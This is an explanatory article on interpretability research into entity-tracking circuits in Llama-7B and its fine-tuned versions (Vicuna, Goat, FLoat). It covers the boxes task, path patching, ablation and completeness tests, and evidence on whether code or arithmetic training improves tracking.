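# Entity-tracking circuits in language models and how fine-tuning strengthens them

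## What is entity tracking, and what is a circuit for it?

Entity tracking is the ability to identify which properties or contents belong to which thing as a text progresses. For example, a language model needs it to continue a recipe sensibly, because the next step depends on what is already in the bowl. To study how a model does this internally, researchers tend to use simplified prompts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple".

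In principle, this means identifying the box named in the last sentence, finding the earlier mention of that box, and retrieving the object paired with it. The answer is only in the prompt. General knowledge doesn't help, because apples are no more likely than computers to be in Box F.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, located the parts of one small model, Llama-7B, that do this job. They then looked for the same parts in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of the three had only arithmetic in their fine-tuning, yet they answered 82% of the box questions correctly, compared with 66% for the original.

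### The boxes task

The box task comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023), whose version is much harder than the prompt above. A text describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects drawn from a set of 100 ordinary nouns (book, rock, brain). Up to twelve operations follow, which put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. The text ends after naming one box, and the model must list its current contents. In one example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. One operation moves the glass to Box 4, another moves a guitar from Box 2 to Box 6, and three more affect only other boxes. The correct answer is the guitar and the knife, and a model gets no credit if it omits either or adds another object.

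Kim and Schuster built the task this way because an earlier test was too easy. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) had given a model descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain. They then trained a classifier to predict the state of each beaker from the model's internal activations, and it got about 75% right. But nearly 63% of the beaker states in the test were the same as at the start, and many of the others were empty, which can be inferred from the word "drain" without any tracking. Kim and Schuster calculated that only 12.4% of the cases required following changes through the text, and on those the classifier scored 3.1%. The boxes task therefore has no instruction that empties a box regardless of its contents, and any object could be in any box.

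For the circuit study, Prakash and colleagues simplified this task. They kept the seven boxes but dropped the operations, so the objects never move. Each box holds one object and is labeled with a random letter. Each object is a word that the model handles as a single unit, so one prediction gives the whole answer. Prakash and colleagues also changed the descriptions to say that an object is in a box, where Kim and Schuster had written that the box contains the object.

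The order is reversed to block a shortcut. In the original order, the text says early on that Box F contains the apple, and the prompt ends with "Box F contains the". A model can get this right by finding the same words earlier in the text and copying whatever came next, without relating any object to any box. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found components in very small models that do this kind of copying. They named these components induction heads, which look up an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Copying fails when the object comes first, because "Box F" is then followed by a comma and the computer. The model has to use the label to retrieve something that came before it.

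It is debatable whether a task without operations still counts as tracking. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) treats boxes that no operation has touched as trivial cases, because copying from the initial description is enough. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) classifies the circuit study as work on "binding", the ability to represent which thing goes with which while nothing changes, and calls binding a prerequisite of entity tracking. "Binding" seems the more accurate label, but calling the circuit an "entity tracking" circuit does no harm as long as one remembers that it was found on the static case. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes the box task as the most influential earlier evaluation, but argues that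 even following objects as they move between numbered boxes differs from the implicit updating people do when they read a story.

### How a transformer moves information around

Llama-7B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. It then passes these vectors through 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads and an MLP, a block that works on each token position separately.

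Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far, so a late layer can read what an early one wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

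Each token position has its own residual stream, and only attention heads move information between positions. This makes the boxes prompt difficult, because the model makes its prediction from the stream at the final "the", while "apple" may be about fifty tokens earlier.

A head does this with three small computations. From the residual stream at the current position it computes a query. From the stream at that position and at each earlier one, it computes a key and a value. It scores each key by its dot product with the query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and adds it, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at the current position. Writing x_i for the stream at position i, and leaving out a scaling constant:

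weight_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

output_i = W_O × (sum over j of weight_ij × W_V x_j)

The head learns its four W matrices in training. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate. Suppose a head's query at the final "the" matches the key at "apple" much better than it matches the other keys. Nearly all the attention weight then goes to "apple", the head copies information about that word into the final stream, and "apple" becomes a likely next token.

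But why would the query fit "apple" and not "computer"? The word "the" contains no hint of it. Something has to bring the hint into the stream beforehand, and usually that is a head in an earlier layer. Heads can build on each other in this way because they all read from and write to the same streams. If an earlier head writes into the stream from which a later head computes its query, it changes where the later head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. If the earlier head writes at a position that the later head copies from, it changes what the later head copies, which is V-composition. (There is also K-composition, through the keys, which again affects where a head attends.)

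V-composition and Q-composition could both occur in a single boxes prompt. One head might write information about the first mention of Box F at the last "F". A second head, in a later layer, attends from the final "the" to that "F" and copies the information, which is V-composition. A third head at "the", in a still later layer, has this information in its query and therefore attends to "apple", which is Q-composition.

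### Circuits, and how to test for one

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that performs a given task. In the boxes study, the components are attention heads at particular token positions, so head 3 of layer 21 at the last token, for example, counts separately from the same head at another position. Prakash and colleagues kept all the MLP blocks because they were more interested in how information moves between tokens than in how the model transforms it.

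The same team's slides for *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* give 55,296 candidates, which is Llama-7B's 1,024 heads times 54 token positions. Looking at where each head attends narrows these down. But a head may attend to "apple" and write nothing that affects the answer, so the only way to find out whether it matters is to interfere with it.

Researchers usually identify the components of a circuit by activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one run (its activation) with the same component's output from another run. For example, two prompts might list the same objects in the same boxes, but the first ends by naming Box F, which holds the apple, and the second ends by naming Box Q, which holds the computer. Researchers run the second prompt and save one head's output at the last token. They then run the first prompt again, replacing that head's output at the last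 token with the saved one. If the model now answers "computer", the head was carrying information that decides the answer. If it still answers "apple", the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may have carried the same information and compensated for the change. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what passes along the route from one chosen component to another.

Mean ablation disables a component by replacing its output with its average output over many inputs. Suppose a head normally copies the name of the object into the final stream. Its average output over hundreds of prompts with different objects might still indicate that some household object comes next, but it can no longer favour the apple. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but the later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, so the model could fail for reasons unrelated to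 the boxes.

Ablation can also test a whole circuit at once. Researchers ablate every head outside the circuit and count how many prompts the model still gets right. If accuracy barely drops, the heads in the circuit are enough for the task, at least with the MLP blocks running as usual.

### Fine-tuning and the four models

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a huge and varied body of text and training it further on something narrower. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model can change. This takes a lot of memory for a large model and produces a complete new copy for each task.

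*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. A weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns becomes W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The method is still in use. *BaLoRA* (2026), for example, builds a Bayesian variant of it.

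After training, one can add BA to W₀ and discard the separate matrices. The resulting model has the same layers and heads as the base model it was fine-tuned from, but somewhat different weights. This makes circuits easier to compare, because each head in the fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model.

The base model in the boxes study is Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Meta trained it on publicly available text. Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations that users shared on a site called ShareGPT.

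Liu and Low (2023) made Goat-7B, the arithmetic model, by fine-tuning Llama-7B with LoRA on about a million question-and-answer pairs, which they generated with a short program. The questions ask for sums, differences, products and quotients of whole numbers, in hundreds of different wordings. For long multiplication and division, the answers include the working. To multiply 397 by 4,429, for example, the model writes 397 as 300 + 90 + 7, multiplies each part by 4,429, and adds the results. None of the training questions involve boxes. The written-out working is somewhat similar to the boxes task, because the model has to copy the right number from the right place earlier in the text, but that may not be why the training carries over.

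Prakash and colleagues trained the fourth model, FLoat-7B, themselves. They used the same arithmetic data that Goat-7B was trained on, but without LoRA, so all of the model's weights could change. If Goat-7B uses the old circuit, that might be because LoRA left less room for training to create a new one, but this explanation would not apply to FLoat-7B.

All four models date from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards. They are suited to studying whether fine-tuning builds a new mechanism or improves the old one, because they share a base and their weights are open, so anyone can patch and ablate them. Any difference between Goat-7B and Llama-7B came from the arithmetic training. That training might have produced a separate circuit for boxes, in which case the heads that Llama-7B uses for the task should matter little in Goat-7B. Or Goat-7B might use the same heads, which now perform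 the task better.

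## Do models trained on code or arithmetic track entities better?

Training on code seems to improve entity tracking. On the original boxes task, open models with extra code training mostly do better than the models they came from, some of them much better. The evidence for arithmetic training is weaker. It raised scores a lot on the circuit study's simplified task, but on the original task FLoat-7B, one of the two arithmetic models, did slightly worse overall than Llama-7B.

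### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The idea that training on code improves entity tracking comes from Kim and Schuster. They gave the boxes task to GPT-3 (davinci, with 175 billion weights), the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, and two sizes of Flan-T5, a much smaller text model fine-tuned on about 1,600 tasks with written instructions. Each prompt began with an instruction and two worked examples.

Copying is enough to get untouched boxes right, so they reported accuracy separately by the number of operations that had affected each box. They also built a fairly strong random baseline. For each box, it randomly picks zero to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as that box. If a box starts with a glass and a knife, loses the glass and gains a guitar, the baseline picks only from those three objects.

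On boxes whose contents had changed, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline. After seven operations on a box, it still gave the exact contents more than 25% of the time. Flan-T5 and GPT-3 mostly repeated the starting contents, and GPT-3 got worse at repeating them when there were operations on the box.

To check whether GPT-3.5 was just filling in a pattern from the worked examples, Kim and Schuster used almost entirely different words in the examples and the test, such as "Move the car from Box 1" in one and "Pick up the furby in Container A" in the other. Accuracy dropped only a little, and only for boxes with more than two operations.

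GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 differ in at least two ways, because OpenAI trained the newer model on code and on human feedback. Kim and Schuster therefore compared six models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The three trained on code did better than the other three. Feedback can't explain the difference, because one of the models trained on code, code-davinci-002, had no training on human feedback. But OpenAI had published little about these models, not even the size of the GPT-3.5 ones, so other differences could have mattered.

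Text models can also learn the task with direct training. When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, the model underlying Flan-T5, on box descriptions, it became nearly perfect on new ones. The same network trained from random weights did much worse, almost always answering that the box was empty. So pretraining on text had given T5 something that helped it learn the task, even though Flan-T5 showed no sign of it when prompted.

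### Adding code to open models

In 2024 the same two researchers, now with Shubham Toshniwal, tested the code hypothesis on models whose training was better documented. They compared each base model with a version trained further on code. The pairs were Llama 2 and Code Llama (at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights), DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder (7 billion), and Gemma and CodeGemma (8 billion). They kept the two worked examples and the random baseline, and asked each model to list the contents of all seven boxes. Smaller models often broke the required format, so the team restricted the output to text that fitted it.

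Code Llama 13B, Code Llama 70B and DeepSeek-Coder all consistently beat their base models on boxes with at least one operation. The 70B base model was already close to perfect on boxes with no operations, so code training improved only its tracking of changes. Code Llama 7B and CodeGemma gained much less. Neither Llama 2 7B nor Code Llama 7B beat the random baseline on any box that an operation had changed.

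Kim and colleagues suggest that both the size of the model and the amount of code matter. DeepSeek-Coder is as small as Code Llama 7B but had 2 trillion tokens of additional training, compared with 500 billion. The gain in the 70B version of Code Llama could come from size, more code, or both, because *Code Llama* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, reports 1 trillion tokens for the 70B version and 500 billion for the others. The difference between the 7B and 13B versions is better evidence that size matters, because both had the same amount of additional training.

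A more basic problem with these pairs is that Code Llama was trained on more tokens in total than Llama 2, so another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text might have helped as well. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, raise this objection and avoid it by training their own small models, with about 374 million weights, from scratch. In one series, they replaced part of the text with code and kept the total at 132 billion tokens. In another, they added code to 132 billion tokens of text and trained text-only models on the same total amount for comparison.

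More code helped with arithmetic and with turning English sentences into logical formulas. A simplified version of the formula task includes harder examples that combine familiar pieces in new ways. On these examples, the best-fit line for the first series rises by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. In the second series, models trained with code did better on them than text-only models trained for just as long. But code made models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones and at answering some general-knowledge questions.

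Petty and colleagues did not include the boxes task, and it isn't obvious whether training on code would help or hurt performance on it. Its answers are in English, like those of the tasks where code hurt performance, but its format is as rigid as a small program's. Extra training alone didn't explain the gains they found on formulas, which makes it more believable that code itself caused the gains on boxes. A direct test would still need a Llama 2 model trained on 500 billion more tokens of text rather than code.

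### Is code necessary?

Code may mainly help with the boxes format. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron tested models on short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving things like keys and scarves between drawers and bags. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a correct continuation than to an incorrect one. Pythia, a model with only 410 million weights, did about as well as the human participants, who averaged 79% when choosing between two answers. Two models with about 70 billion weights, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were close to perfect.

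This is a much easier test than listing the exact contents of a box. Random guessing scores 50%, and in some of the published examples the wrong continuation includes a container that wasn't in the story, so a model could choose correctly just by favouring words that have already appeared. Pythia's training data included some code, so Drożdż and Heilbron's results don't show whether a model trained on no code would do as well. They are good evidence that small models can follow objects through a simple story without specialised code training, but they don't undermine the finding that more code improves performance on the box task.

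### Adding mathematics

Mathematics is also highly structured, so one might expect it to help in the same way. Kim and colleagues tested four pairs of models and found no consistent benefit:

- OpenMathMistral is Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on 1.8 million solutions to maths problems. It was worse than Mistral in most cases, with a marginal gain on boxes that had seven operations.
- DeepSeek-Math, which continues from DeepSeek-Coder, scored about the same as DeepSeek-Coder.
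- Llemma 34B, which continues from Code Llama 34B, got 47.86% on boxes with at least one operation, against 45.46% for Code Llama.
- FLoat-7B, the arithmetic model from the circuit study, barely differed from Llama-7B on boxes with operations.

This is weaker evidence against a benefit from mathematics than it might seem, because none of the pairs adds a large amount of mathematics to a model without extra code. OpenMathMistral was fine-tuned on about 1.5 gigabytes of data, far less than Code Llama's 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek-Math's 120 billion tokens were closer to that amount, but it started from a model already trained on a lot of code. If code and mathematics teach the same skill, the mathematics may have added little.

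The DeepSeek-Math result slightly eases the earlier concern that any additional training might improve tracking. If it did, 120 billion more tokens should probably have helped more than they did.

### Why does arithmetic help in one test and not in the other?

Prakash and colleagues got a very different result for arithmetic. On their simplified task, where guessing among the seven objects gives 14%, the arithmetic models Goat-7B and FLoat-7B both scored 82%, compared with 66% for Llama-7B and 67% for Vicuna-7B. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The arithmetic gain is therefore far too large to be noise, but Vicuna's extra point could easily be chance. One arithmetic model was fine-tuned with LoRA and the other by changing all the weights, with no visible difference in accuracy.

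Kim and colleagues then ran Llama-7B and FLoat-7B on the original task. The table shows both sets of results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Simplified task | Original task, untouched boxes | Original task, one or more operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 97.93 | 4.34 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | not tested | not tested |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82 | not tested | not tested |
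| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82 | 89.33 | 5.85 |

On boxes with operations, FLoat-7B scored a point and a half higher than Llama-7B, but neither model beat the random baseline. This gain means little because both models are basically unable to follow changes to a box's contents. On all boxes together, FLoat-7B scored 27.55% and Llama-7B scored 28.67%.

The results on the untouched boxes are more puzzling. These boxes are the closest match to the simplified task, which has no operations either, yet arithmetic training raised the score on the simplified task by 16 points and lowered the score on the untouched boxes by almost 9. Llama-7B itself scored 66% on the simplified task and 98% on the untouched boxes, so the simplified task is the harder of the two for it.

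Kim and colleagues note that they did not expect their numbers to match those of the circuit study, because the task had changed. The two tests differ in at least five ways:

- Word order. The original wording allows the copying shortcut for untouched boxes, while the object-first wording of the simplified task blocks it.
- Contents and labels. The original boxes have numbers instead of letters, and can hold more than one object.
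- Surrounding text. An untouched box in the original task can still appear in a text full of operations on other boxes, which may distract the model.
- Prompt. The original task comes with an instruction and two worked examples, and the model lists every box. The simplified prompt has about 54 tokens, which leaves no room for examples, and asks about one box.
- Scoring. The circuit study checks one predicted word, while the original task requires the exact set of objects.

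Any of these five features could be responsible, alone or together. Word order is an obvious candidate for explaining Llama-7B's 98%, because copying would work well there, but it doesn't explain why arithmetic training lowered that score. Neither team changed the features one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

Prompting alone can move scores by this much without any change to the model's weights. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on boxes that one operation had changed. With no instruction and no examples, it got 28.8% right. An instruction raised this to 75.2%, and two worked examples with all boxes listed raised it to 91.5%.

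Fine-tuning can also change how well a model answers in a particular format without making it better at tracking. Drożdż and Heilbron compared versions of OLMo 2 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning improved answers to open questions about the stories by up to 52 percentage points. But it did not help the models tell correct continuations from incorrect ones, and the smallest model's score on that task fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Arithmetic training could likewise have raised or lowered scores without changing tracking. Patching heads can show whether the retrieval itself has changed.

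The circuit study therefore has only a fairly narrow improvement to explain. Arithmetic training made Llama-7B much better at finding the one object in a box when nothing moves and the object comes first, but not noticeably better at following changes. Prakash and colleagues, citing Kim and Schuster, presented their gain as fitting a general pattern in which structured data improves tracking. But that earlier evidence was about code, and later tests don't support extending it to mathematics.

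### How newer models score

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. In the 2024 comparison, instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B scored highest, with 64.9% on boxes with at least one operation. Tang and colleagues reported higher scores in 2026 for Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model from 2024. With two worked examples and all boxes listed, it scored 91.5% after one operation, 74.3% after three and 55.3% after seven. They used the object-first wording, so the comparison is not exact, but 55.3% is about twice GPT-3.5's score after seven operations.

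The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on this task. A 2024 model already does it well, so the task probably reveals little about the limits of current models. The older scores are still useful for studying which kinds of training helped, because they come from pairs of models that can be compared.

### Why might code help?

Kim and Schuster suggest that code gives a model more training in tracking. Suppose a program sets x to 3, adds 2 to it several lines later and then prints it. To predict the output, a model has to track the value of x, much as it has to track the contents of Box 6. Ordinary text requires this too, but often less strictly, since many different next sentences would be acceptable. Kim and Schuster also mention an older idea that code provides "grounding", a connection between words and what they are about.

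*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists three broader reasons proposed in earlier work: code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of smaller ones, and is less ambiguous than natural language. To separate the effects of such properties, the study fine-tunes models on matching sets of instructions in natural language and in code, and alters the data in controlled ways.

Petty and colleagues found that models trained on more code were better at putting the right noun in the right role, such as who ate and what was eaten. These models were generally no better at balancing brackets, so that skill probably doesn't explain why they produced better formulas. Assigning nouns to roles is a different task from tracking which object belongs to which box, but the two are at least somewhat alike.

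All of these explanations are still guesses for the boxes task. Kim and Schuster point out that the models trained on code might be better at some other skill the task needs, such as working out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Kim and colleagues leave how code helps to future work.

The obvious next step would be to compare the circuits in Llama 2 and Code Llama, as Prakash and colleagues did for Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Tang and colleagues traced circuits in Code Llama 13B, including for boxes whose contents change, but not in Llama 2 13B, so we can't tell which parts of those circuits came from the code training.

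The closest study of learning over time is Wu, Geiger and Millière's *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). They trained a transformer on small programs in which one variable can refer to another. If one line sets a to 7 and another sets b to a, the model has to follow the chain to find the value of b. They patched the residual stream at different points in training and found that the model first learned shortcuts tied to particular lines of the program. It later developed a general mechanism that follows the chain step by step through successive layers, building on the shortcuts rather than replacing them.

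That fits the idea that training tends to extend what a model already has. But this model was trained only on such programs, so we can't learn from it how code affects a language model that can already find an apple in a box. The boxes circuit has been compared before and after training only for arithmetic and conversation data. Code training, which has produced better results on the original task, might strengthen the same heads or add a mechanism that Llama-7B lacks for following changes.

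## Which attention heads carry the answer to the output?

In Llama-7B, 40 attention heads at the last token attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Another 32 heads, counting a head once for each token where it acts, supply the information that directs those 40 to the correct object. Prakash and colleagues found both groups by working backwards from the output, searching at each stage for heads that affected those they had already found.

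### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not how. Suppose replacing the output of an early head at the last token makes the model stop answering "apple". The head may have raised the probability of "apple" directly, or it may have influenced a later head that did. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it changes only the input that one destination receives from one head.

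Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the answer to 26 heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a general formalism for claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

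For the boxes task, Prakash and colleagues used 300 prompts and paired each with a noise prompt, which has random objects, box labels and query box. If the original puts the apple in Box F and ends with "Box F contains the", the noise prompt might put a coat in Box M and a bell in Box R, and end with "Box R contains the". For one sending head and one destination, path patching as Wang and colleagues describe it then works like this:

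1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the sending head, which gets its output from the noise prompt. The MLP blocks run as usual.
3. Record what now arrives at the destination. This can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded input at the destination. Let everything after that run normally, and read off the probability of "apple".

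Fixing the other heads in step 2 ensures that the change can't reach the destination through a third head.

Prakash and colleagues scored each path by how much of the correct word's probability it destroyed. With p_org for the probability in the original run and p_patch for the probability after patching:

score = (p_patch − p_org) / p_org

For example, if the probability of "apple" falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the score is (0.20 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −0.75, so the patch has removed three quarters of the original probability. A fall from 0.40 to 0.10 gets the same score. A score of zero means the path made no difference, and a positive score means the head was making the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two strong heads with this negative effect in GPT-2 small and included them in their circuit. Prakash and colleagues kept only the paths with the most negative scores, so their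 circuit contains only heads that make the correct answer more likely.

### Working backwards from the output

Prakash and colleagues first looked for the heads that directly affect the output, and they called the 50 with the strongest effect Group A. These heads act at the last token and attend mainly to the correct object.

The heads can't be finding "apple" by its box label, because each token only receives information from earlier tokens, and in "The apple is in Box F" the label comes after the object. Neither the residual stream at "apple" nor the key a head computes from it contains any information about Box F. The query at the final "the" must therefore match something else about "apple", such as the word itself or its place in the list.

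The next search, for heads that affect Group A's queries, found 10 heads (Group B) that also act at the last token. They attend to the second "F", the label in the last sentence, and copy information from it. A search at that label found 25 heads (Group C) that affect what Group B copies, and a search at the first "F" found five heads (Group D) that affect what Group C copies.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. The researchers chose the round numbers 50, 10, 25 and 5, then tested whether all 90 heads were needed.

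### The circuit on one prompt

Run forwards on "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the", the circuit does this:

Group D acts first, at the first "F". Its heads attend to tokens in their own segment, "The apple is in Box F", and write what they collect into the stream at that "F". Group C's heads then copy information, including what Group D wrote, from the first "F" to the second through V-composition. Group B copies the result from the second "F" to the final "the", also through V-composition. Group A's heads compute their queries from the stream at "the", which now contains what Group B copied there (Q-composition). They attend to "apple" and copy it, which makes "apple" the most likely next word.

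Prakash and colleagues based the groups' names on later experiments, which suggest that Groups B and C pass on mostly the object's position. The table also shows how many heads remained after pruning.

| Group | Acts at | Attends to | Affects | Heads before pruning | Heads after pruning | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, Structure Reader | first "F" | its own segment | values of Group C | 5 | 5 | 8–12 |
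| C, Position Detector | second "F" | first "F" | values of Group B | 25 | 20 | 1–13 |
| B, Position Transmitter | final "the" | second "F" | queries of Group A | 10 | 7 | 11–19 |
| A, Value Fetcher | final "the" | "apple" | the output | 50 | 40 | 14–29 |

The wiring is between the groups as wholes and can't hold for every pair of heads. A head can only affect heads in later layers, and Group D starts in layer 8 (layers are numbered 0 to 31). Eight of the 20 heads in Group C are in layer 8 or earlier, so they receive nothing from Group D, and whatever they contribute must come from another source.

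### From 90 heads to 72

Prakash and colleagues then removed heads that added little, using a test called minimality. Removing one head at a time would be misleading, because the 50 heads in Group A do much the same job and the others could cover for any one of them. The test therefore measures what a head contributes when some of its partners are already missing:

contribution of a head = (accuracy without the partners − accuracy without the partners and the head) / accuracy without the partners and the head

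Suppose the circuit's accuracy is 50% with the head's partners removed, and 48% with the head removed as well. The head's contribution is the 2-point drop divided by 48, or about 4%. Heads that contributed less than 1% were dropped from the circuit.

A head's partners come from its own group. For each other head in the group, Prakash and colleagues measured accuracy with that head removed alone and then with the head under test removed too. They ranked the other heads by the difference between the two accuracies and used up to the top 30% as partners. Wang and colleagues had mostly removed a head's entire class, but that doesn't work here because no single head could restore the answer without the rest of Group A.

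This removed 18 of the 90 heads. But at an accuracy of 50%, the 1% cutoff is only half a percentage point, or two to three of the 500 test prompts. Another sample of prompts might well have led to a slightly different set of heads, so the exact list matters less than the groups and their strongest members.

Some heads appear more than once among the remaining 72, at different token positions. The paper lists head 23 of layer 11 in Groups B, C and D, head 23 of layer 12 in B and D, and heads 0 and 14 of layer 13 in both B and C. That leaves 67 distinct heads, about 6.5% of the model's 1,024.

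### Checking the route by blocking attention

A different method, attention knockout, gives the same route. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. They did this for a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

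Prakash and colleagues blocked attention between two tokens in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time. If restoring attention in a layer recovered accuracy, that layer was carrying information the model needed. The last token depended on the second "F" through earlier layers and on the correct object through later ones. The second "F" depended on the first "F", also through earlier layers. Blocking the last token's attention to a randomly chosen token did not reduce accuracy.

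This is good evidence for the route because it uses no noise prompts and doesn't depend on how anyone ranked the heads. However, it doesn't show which heads in a layer carry the answer. The method can also miss a link that the model normally uses but doesn't need, because information can still travel through other tokens when that link is blocked.

Both methods indicate that the model gets "apple" from the word "apple" itself. Because the first "F" comes after "apple", heads there could instead have copied the word, and the later groups could have passed it to the output. The last token would then not have had to attend to "apple".

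*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. The model has to output the letter of the correct answer, and the most important heads at the last token attend to that letter rather than to the text of the answer. Heads in earlier layers attend from the last token to the text of the correct answer and affect the queries of the heads that attend to the letter. Groups B and A are connected by the same kind of Q-composition, in which one set of heads identifies the correct item and another retrieves what to output. The task is different, so this doesn't confirm the boxes circuit, but it makes the design seem less likely to be specific to Llama-7B.

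### Are these heads enough?

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit can reproduce alone. Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and divided the accuracy that remained by the accuracy of the whole model. Both accuracies were 66%, so the circuit in Llama-7B has a faithfulness of 1.0.

Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position served as a comparison, and they got essentially nothing right. This rules out the possibility that any 72 heads would do, but it is a weak test, because almost any circuit that still worked a little would beat them. Guessing from the list would score 14%, so the random circuits have lost even the ability to name something from it.

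A circuit can also be faithful without including everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half the mechanism.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit includes everything, both should suffer equally. If the model does better, something outside the circuit must be helping. Prakash and colleagues removed each group in turn, and also ten random selections of heads from the circuit:

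| Heads removed | Whole model, % correct | Circuit, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Group A | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Group B | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| Group C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Group D | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| random selections (average) | 11 | 0 | about 10 |

So the circuit is incomplete, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge. Without Group A, the whole model's 19% is only a little above the 14% from guessing, so the gap may mostly reflect an ability to name some object from the list. The 23% without Group B is better evidence that the model has another way to find the right object.

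Group C seems to be the bottleneck. Without it, the model almost never answers correctly, so no other part of the model can replace it. Group D matters much less, since the model loses only eight points without it. This is consistent with many Group C heads coming too early to depend on Group D.

Wang and colleagues also ran a harsher test, searching step by step for the heads whose removal would produce the largest gap. Their circuit passed the two milder tests but failed this one badly, with a gap of up to 87% of the model's original performance. Prakash and colleagues ran only the milder tests. Their circuit already shows gaps on those tests, and a step-by-step search would probably find larger ones.

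*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness differently, calling a circuit complete if removing it hurts the model about as much as removing everything. The boxes circuit would look better by this definition. Removing Group C alone leaves only 4%, so removing all 72 heads would probably leave almost nothing. The circuit can therefore be close to indispensable even though other heads also contribute.

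### Backup heads

Some of the missing heads may be backup heads, which normally do little but take over when others fail. Wang and colleagues discovered them by accident when they disabled the three heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. They repeated path patching with those three heads disabled, found other heads doing the copying, and added eight of these to their circuit.

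The effect also appears outside that task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer often appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that several families of models also compensate for the removal of single heads on ordinary text. This compensation was partial and very uneven, ranging from almost none to cases where the model did better without the head.

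Some of the compensation for a removed head happens without backup heads. Before a model computes its output, it rescales the final residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for around 30% of the compensation for a head's direct effect. They note that the kind of rescaling Llama uses has the same effect.

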